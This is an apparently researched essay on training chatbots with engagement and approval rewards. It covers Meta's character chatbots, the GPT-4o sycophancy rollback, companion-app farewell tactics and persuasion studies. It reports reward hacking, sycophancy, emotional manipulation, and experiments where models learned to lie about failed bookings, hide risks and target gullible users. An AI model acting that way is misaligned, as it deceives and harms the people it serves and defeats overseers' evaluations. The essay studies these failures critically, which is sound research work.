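The table gives Nie and colleagues' results for the versions released after launch. A dagger marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
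|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
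| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's researchers report improvements in 7 of 8 versions, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The count of seven holds for each measure separately. Version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth, so six versions improved on both measures. For four of those six, both intervals excluded zero.

The eight lifts compound to roughly 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. This estimate is generous because it assumes that each version was tested against its predecessor and that every gain lasted beyond its test week. People may chat more with a new version just because it is new, and seven days is a short time to see whether that effect fades.

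Some of the gain also came from images. Version 9 let users ask a character for an image, and in Meta's test that feature increased breadth by 1.7%, about the same as the version's total gain. In version 10 the model could add an image without being asked, which the researchers call the main driver of engagement in that release. These features improved the product, but the engagement they added is weak evidence that training improved the conversation.

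### Version 12

Version 12 was Meta's best release yet, according to the reward model's scores on user traffic. Its replies outscored the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while the figure for successful versions had mostly been between 50% and 65%. But with real users, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, so people who used the chatbots chatted somewhat less.

In offline tests on internal traffic, the reward model rated version 12 above the version it was meant to replace in only 43.7% of comparisons, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues conclude that RL had pushed the model toward kinds of reply that the reward model scored unreliably, so high scores no longer meant much. Meta's advertising team had stopped AdLlama's training early to avoid this problem.

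The reward models' accuracy makes the failure less surprising. On batches of annotated conversations that their training data covered, they matched the annotators' choices between 61% and 75% of the time. On later batches of live chats with annotators, that fell to between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators' choices were also noisy. In a separate experiment, trained reward models matched the label about 71% of the time when three annotators had agreed on it, but only about 60% when it came from one annotator.

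The researchers also mention version 12's heavy use of emoji, which they later reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Their published figures don't fit this explanation well. Emoji appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 15.9% for the very successful version 11 and 20.2% for version 10, though the number in each reply may have grown. Another experiment shows how hard such habits are to remove. The researchers hid all emoji from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

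After version 12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and began to treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. The evidence for the cap is weak. Version 11 had scored 66.5% on user traffic and version 14 later scored 68.1%, yet both were among the most successful releases. The researchers nevertheless write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, which they give elsewhere as 70%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 far more clearly, since it was 27 points and the next largest was 11. But with only one failure in eight releases, almost any rule written afterwards will appear to work.

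### Why thumbs and hearts make poor rewards

Meta trained models to predict five user signals: another message within 10 minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions of further messages and of thumbs-up ranked versions of the chatbot much as the annotator-based reward model did. Using such predictions as rewards would have avoided the need for annotators, but the team judged the models unfit for direct use in RL because of several biases.

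Users often give a thumbs-up late in a conversation. A character that helps someone choose a film may first have to ask what they are in the mood for. The user doesn't rate the question but gives a thumbs-up to the eventual suggestion, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to undervalue questions and favor long answers.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character thanks them or wishes them good night. Using thumbs-ups as a reward therefore encourages pleasantries and flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

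The share of positive reactions differs widely between topics, for example between romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the topic, without judging the reply. In RL, such a model would give similar scores to all replies to the same prompt, so the chatbot would learn little from them. But if a reply can change the subject, RL would reward the chatbot for steering people toward whichever topic gets the most thumbs-up.

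Finally, a user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply. The reward model then learns to detect a good mood in the earlier turns, even though the latest reply didn't cause it.

Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues, did train on a signal of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They worked on the company's general assistant, Meta AI, where users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, then added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of either 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one.

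The model also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the helpfulness score of the version with the higher weight fell 16%.

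Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That was a correlation, and they report no retention figures for the trained models. Training on hearts, which were meant to stand in for long-term use, led an assistant to end conversations. This is one of the clearest cases of reward hacking in the field's live tests.

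### One reply in training, one week in testing

Annotators' preferences remained the main reward for Meta's characters. Meta used predictions of whether users would send another message or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. It used engagement breadth and depth to judge finished versions, not as scores in training, so the outcome metric served mostly to select versions.

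Engineers also used engagement metrics to choose training methods. In A/B tests, the newer RL algorithm scored 1.5% higher on breadth, and training on prompts from the latest model's traffic scored 10.6% higher on depth than training on older prompts. Engineers changed the data or the recipe in response to the results and tried again, so information about engagement reached the model largely through people. The eight release tests understate how much of this information reached the model.

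In the RL stage, Meta scored a single new reply to a fixed conversation history. The score did not take into account what the person wrote next or whether they came back the following day. The A/B test, however, counted a week of behavior, so a version that happened to bring people back could win even though no training step had rewarded it for doing so. The length of the test therefore matters for agency pressure. Still, a handful of such tests is more likely to preserve a habit, such as ending replies with a question, than to produce a system that plans.

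Judging chatbots by return visits is older than Meta's project. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe experiments at the chatbot company Chai Research that did no RL. A language model wrote four replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the best one. The researchers tried reward models trained to predict different things and compared each with a chatbot that had none:

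| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three models, the one based on predicting whether the chat would continue produced the longest chats but was the worst at keeping users for a month, so a company that looked only at session length would have picked the wrong model for retention. People apparently came back for replies they didn't want to replace.

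Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has come closer to training on return visits. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about users' behavior, including whether they would return within a given number of days. They first used it to choose among four candidate replies in conversations with simulated users. Choosing by predicted return alone raised expected retention by 0.8 percentage points, about half the gain from using a hand-weighted mix of 26 signals. The return predictions hardly differed between candidates, because a single reply has very little effect on whether someone returns days later.

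Choosing replies by other single signals also had harmful effects. Choosing the reply that users were most likely to agree with raised expected retention almost as much as the mix did. But simulated users wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less. Choosing replies to elicit long user messages had the opposite effect and drew people into rumination.

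Slingshot then trained a model on pairs of replies ranked by the mix of 26 signals. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers also tried full RL on the same reward in simulation. Expected retention rose about as much as with the best of the other methods, but the chatbot's replies grew from 116 words to 253 and users disengaged more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward that is safe for choosing between replies can be unsafe for RL. Meta is cautious about thumbs-up for much the same reason, though the evidence from Ash on this point comes from simulated users.

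### What a week of chatting leaves out

Meta's researchers say their product serves entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being. Depth doesn't measure it, because a message that someone sends at three in the morning instead of sleeping counts as much as any other. The researchers did track safety and many features of the model's replies. For example, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

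Slingshot did not measure symptoms of depression in its live test either. Its researchers say questionnaires are hard to administer at that scale, while return visits are logged automatically. They cite an association between use of Ash and improvement in symptoms, but people who are getting better may be more inclined to keep using the app.

Studies of other companion apps have mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The associations were small, and because the second survey measured all three things at once, it can't show whether chatting replaced time with friends or made up for a lack of it. *AI Companions as Hyper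 Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day randomized trial with 183 participants in which word games were more habit-forming than a daily chat with an AI companion.

The evidence is firmer on what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies for six tactics, such as telling the user they were leaving too soon, implying the companion would suffer, or hinting at something the user would miss.

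The study found at least one tactic in 59% of replies to farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It found none on Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps; with Flourish included, it would be 31%. Many users never see such a reply because they leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a goodbye, although the share was much higher in long chats.

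The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

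| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say first | 3.60 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 74 |
| It demands an answer before they leave | 1.46 | 60 |
| It complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| It needs them and exists only for them | 0.93 | 70 |

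All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people wrote back to object, but enjoyment explained none of them. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave.

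Telling someone there is one more thing to say isn't always manipulative, because it may be true. When used to keep people from leaving, it is the most troubling of the five tactics, because it worked best and provoked no detectable backlash. A test like Meta's might eventually weed out a companion that role-plays grabbing users by the arm, if enough of them quit within the week. It would probably keep the one-more-thing message, which increases depth by adding messages and makes a reply within 10 minutes more likely. However, the participants were paid strangers in a single session, and they stated only whether they intended to quit.

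This evidence doesn't show that training on engagement produced the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the tactics came from optimization, developers' instructions or something else in the models' training. The ranking of the apps doesn't establish the cause either, since Chai, which had published its methods for maximizing engagement two years earlier, used the tactics at the lowest rate of the five apps that used them. The audit didn't include Meta's characters, and Nie and colleagues give no figures on how their characters respond when someone says goodbye.

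## User approval: the GPT-4o rollback and experiments on targeted manipulation

The audit of companion apps did not establish whether training had produced the tactics it found. More is known about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because OpenAI publicly explained how it trained the update. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025, and began removing it the following Monday because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

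About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users and, worse, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### A new reward and a favorable test

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with RL on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, a kind of signal that Meta's character team had judged unfit for direct use in RL. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add this reward, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

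Besides adding the new reward, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an example with invented numbers shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward is 0.3 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The total is the main reward plus *w* times the thumbs-up reward. The frank answer scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.86 to 0.76), but the flattering one scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (1.00 to 0.95). The order changes at *w* = 0.4, even though the main reward stays the same.

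Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the favorable metrics against a few people's impressions, and it decided to launch based on the metrics.

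The live test was a weak check because it used the same metric as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up in the test. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it added little independent evidence that the answers were better. A live test could catch the failure of Meta's version 12 because people chatted less. Testers approved of GPT-4o, but their approval didn't reveal the problem because the model had learned to seek approval.

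By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

### What the New York Times reported

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

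| | OpenAI's accounts | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several changes combined; user feedback probably amplified the shift | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Live test | Users seemed to like the model; such tests include "usage patterns" | Users were also more likely to return daily |
| Internal doubts | Some testers thought it felt off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off, and staff opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
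| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced" responses | A March version, GG, which had also been too sycophantic |

The two sources conflict most directly about the internal doubts. Both could be right if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the warning sounds much clearer in the Times's account than in OpenAI's.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The claim that daily returns helped HH win comes from the employees. Even by their account, return visits were used to select a version, while thumbs-up data went into the training reward.

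GG, the version that OpenAI restored, may also have been sycophantic. After HH was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If so, the reward that OpenAI added in April can't be the whole explanation. The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so those cases are not evidence about the April reward in particular.

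Frequent use may not show that a product is good for people. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, but either way, a company that measured satisfaction by return visits would count them as its most satisfied customers.

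### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Five months before the rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when user approval is the reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used simulated users, partly because giving real people harmful advice would have been unethical. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training.

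In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model. That second model then rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. The reward was the expected rating,

*r* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*)

where *p*(*k*) is the probability that the rater gave to the score *k*. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same question. The updated model then started the next round, and this continued until the ratings stopped rising.

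The researchers wrote four kinds of situation in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one:

| Situation | Why harm earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Users wanted support for a destructive habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors they couldn't see | To claim success, talk users out of booking, or ignore the error |
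| Advice on trying something risky | Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding the gap in the inventory. The behaviors also carried over between situations. A model trained only on advice about risky choices consistently lied about bookings. Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

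The study can't show how often this would happen with real users. Its booking tool never worked, and Williams and colleagues call the link between risky actions and better ratings unrealistic. They designed the feedback to reward harmful behavior, then found that a simple training method reliably produced it, despite the model's earlier safety training. They also cite another team's study, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

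### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would probably not give a thumbs-up to a reply that encouraged the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and give the rest appropriate advice.

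To see why approval ratings lead to this result, suppose 98 of 100 users rate sound advice 7 and harmful encouragement 2, while the two gameable users rate sound advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

| What the model does | Average rating | Harmful replies | Gameable users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.94 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 2 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 100 of 100 | 2 of 2 |
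| Encourages only the gameable users | 7.04 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 2 |

The third policy earns the highest rating, so training pushes toward it. In an A/B test against the first policy, it would look like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply (0.98⁵⁰). A standard benchmark could miss the problem because its questions don't come with the profile of a gullible user.

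On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, the differences disappeared.

Reporting results separately for vulnerable users would reveal the harm, but only if the developer knew how to identify them. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the hints about gullibility and made the profiles differ only in favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than before, possibly because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. With real users, the distinguishing feature could be a hobby or turn of phrase that no safety team would think to check.

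According to the same study, training a model on users' approval can teach it to manipulate particular users, a risk mostly absent with paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With a user, it has a history to draw on and may remember earlier conversations, so it can learn to tailor its tricks to that person. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

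A small percentage of a popular product's users can also be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries equated to 560,000 people. Those users would not necessarily reward harmful advice, but what happened to them would barely change an average over all users.

### Remedies that moved the problem

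Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

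Filtering can backfire, as it did with the booking assistant. The judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This is harder to recognize as deception, and the customer is less likely to discover it.

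In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model still produced harmful replies. It had learned from borderline examples that the judge let through, and its replies were more extreme than any of them. So even a filter that judges each conversation correctly can leave a training set that teaches a model harmful behavior.

### What OpenAI changed

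After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and A/B tests looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

These rules would probably have stopped the April update, because its flattery was easy to notice. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A model that flattered only 2% of users would seem normal to most testers, so the rules offer much less protection against this kind of targeting.

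OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

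A harmless episode with later models suggests that targeted habits may spread. OpenAI had rewarded ChatGPT for a "nerdy" style when users chose that personality, and the reward happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third appeared elsewhere, and OpenAI found that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. If manipulation spread in the same way, it would reach more people, but developers would also have a better chance of noticing it.

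OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes rules on what the company may optimize for. In March 2026, OpenAI said that a section called "No other objectives" commits it to optimizing responses for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The company published a new edition on October 29, 2026, along with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most.

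The new edition also bars ChatGPT from using what it knows about people to steer its answers without their knowledge, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. For example, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the document.

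The commitment on revenue and engagement leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. The company decides which time on the site is beneficial, and it already treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. Because the commitment is about optimizing responses, it also doesn't clearly cover the choice between finished models, in which return visits reportedly mattered in April 2025.

### Adapting without planning

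A model that gives two people opposite advice because they reward different things is behaving in a goal-directed way. It uses information about a person to pick the reply most likely to win that person's approval. This doesn't require long-term planning. In the therapy experiments, Williams and colleagues scored a single reply, so the model only needed to learn a link between a kind of user and a kind of answer.

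The model could also use people's replies during a conversation to distinguish gameable users from ordinary ones, though it often misclassified them. In one experiment, half of the users were gameable, and gameable and ordinary users opened with identical messages. After training, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with ordinary users.

How much evidence the model needs depends on how common gameable users are. In the example of 100 users, harmful encouragement gains 5 rating points with a gameable user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. If only 2% are, the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. When gameable users are rare, a model therefore has to be good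 at reading people to gain from targeting them, which is a different skill from planning ahead.

The researchers also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, and the prompt included repeated requests for the model to explain its motives, so the model may not have been as strategic as it looks. The researchers think training taught it to rationalize whatever earned a reward.

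The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to 10 steps. Training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. These results may reflect the limits of their method, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves.

Rewarding long-term satisfaction would discourage some of these tactics. The lie about a hotel booking, for example, earns a good rating only until the customer arrives at the hotel. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could make quick flattery less effective at earning reward, but a reward that arrives weeks later also creates a stronger incentive for planning. Users who have come to depend on a chatbot may also report high satisfaction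 with it.

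## Measured attitude change: political persuasion and donation appeals

Persuasion researchers ask people the same questions before and after a conversation to measure how far it moved their opinions, whereas a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of such measurements. Adults in the UK chatted by text with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals.

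The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted people's attitudes by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points when they only read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### Choosing one reply out of twelve

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations. It predicted from a partial conversation how far the person's opinion would move. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and, much as at Chai Research, the person saw only the one with the highest score.

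Hackenburg and colleagues call this a form of post-training, but it left the chatbot's parameters unchanged. They trained a reward model on attitude change and used its predictions to choose among the chatbot's replies. This method can't produce a new style of argument, as RL might, because it only selects from replies the chatbot already writes. The team also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which raised persuasion by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

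Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did use attitude change to adjust a model's parameters. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had shifted a reader's rating more than the other. They tested the resulting models on 835 Americans. Imitation training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, but training on the pairs added only 0.03, not a detectable gain.

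The two studies' results conflict on whether imitation helps, perhaps because their starting models and formats were so different. The pairs may have failed because one reader's change of rating is a noisy measure of how persuasive a text is. Measured attitude change has proved useful for choosing replies, but the evidence for using it as a training reward comes mostly from experiments with simulated listeners.

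### Gains in points

The best-known figures from the *Science* study are relative increases in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting. The 51% appears to come from the smallest model in the post-training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, according to the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The table gives the average gains in points and the effect before each gain.

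| Change | Gain in points | Starting effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (estimate) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
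| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 | 41% |

A short instruction to use facts increased persuasion about as much as a reward model built from 56,283 conversations, and far more on commercial models. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. They also think their figures understate the potential of selection, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same prompt.

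The largest gain, between two releases of GPT-4o, came from OpenAI's later training. Outsiders don't know what that training rewarded, so the gain is weak evidence about outcome metrics. The small gain from personal information is more surprising, given the extent of public concern about tailored political messages. In the therapy experiments of Williams and colleagues, by contrast, a model learned to treat a few gullible users differently. The simulated users in those experiments rewarded opposite things, whereas real people seem to respond to much the same arguments on political issues.

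The researchers used a model of their own data to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combination of settings. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

### More claims, and more false ones

The settings that persuaded best were mostly those that made the model make more checkable claims. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

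A smaller share of claims was accurate where persuasion was higher. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims by GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The 500 most persuasive conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore had roughly seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with one inaccurate claim and five accurate ones in the average conversation.

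Optimizing directly for attitude change reduced accuracy much less than prompting for facts or OpenAI's undisclosed training did. When a reward model chose the Llama models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive. The study therefore gives better evidence of lost accuracy from prompting for facts than from rewarding attitude change.

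To test whether false claims caused the persuasion or were a by-product of it, the researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, making more false claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A metric based on attitude change would not particularly reward false claims. It wouldn't penalize them either, and a model that needs 25 facts in nine minutes will run out of true ones sooner than a model that needs five.

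### From opinions to signatures and money

Changing people's stated views is of limited use to a campaign if they don't act on them. An overlapping team tested whether AI can also change what people do in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). A model talked with British adults about a real petition, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Participants could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversation increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

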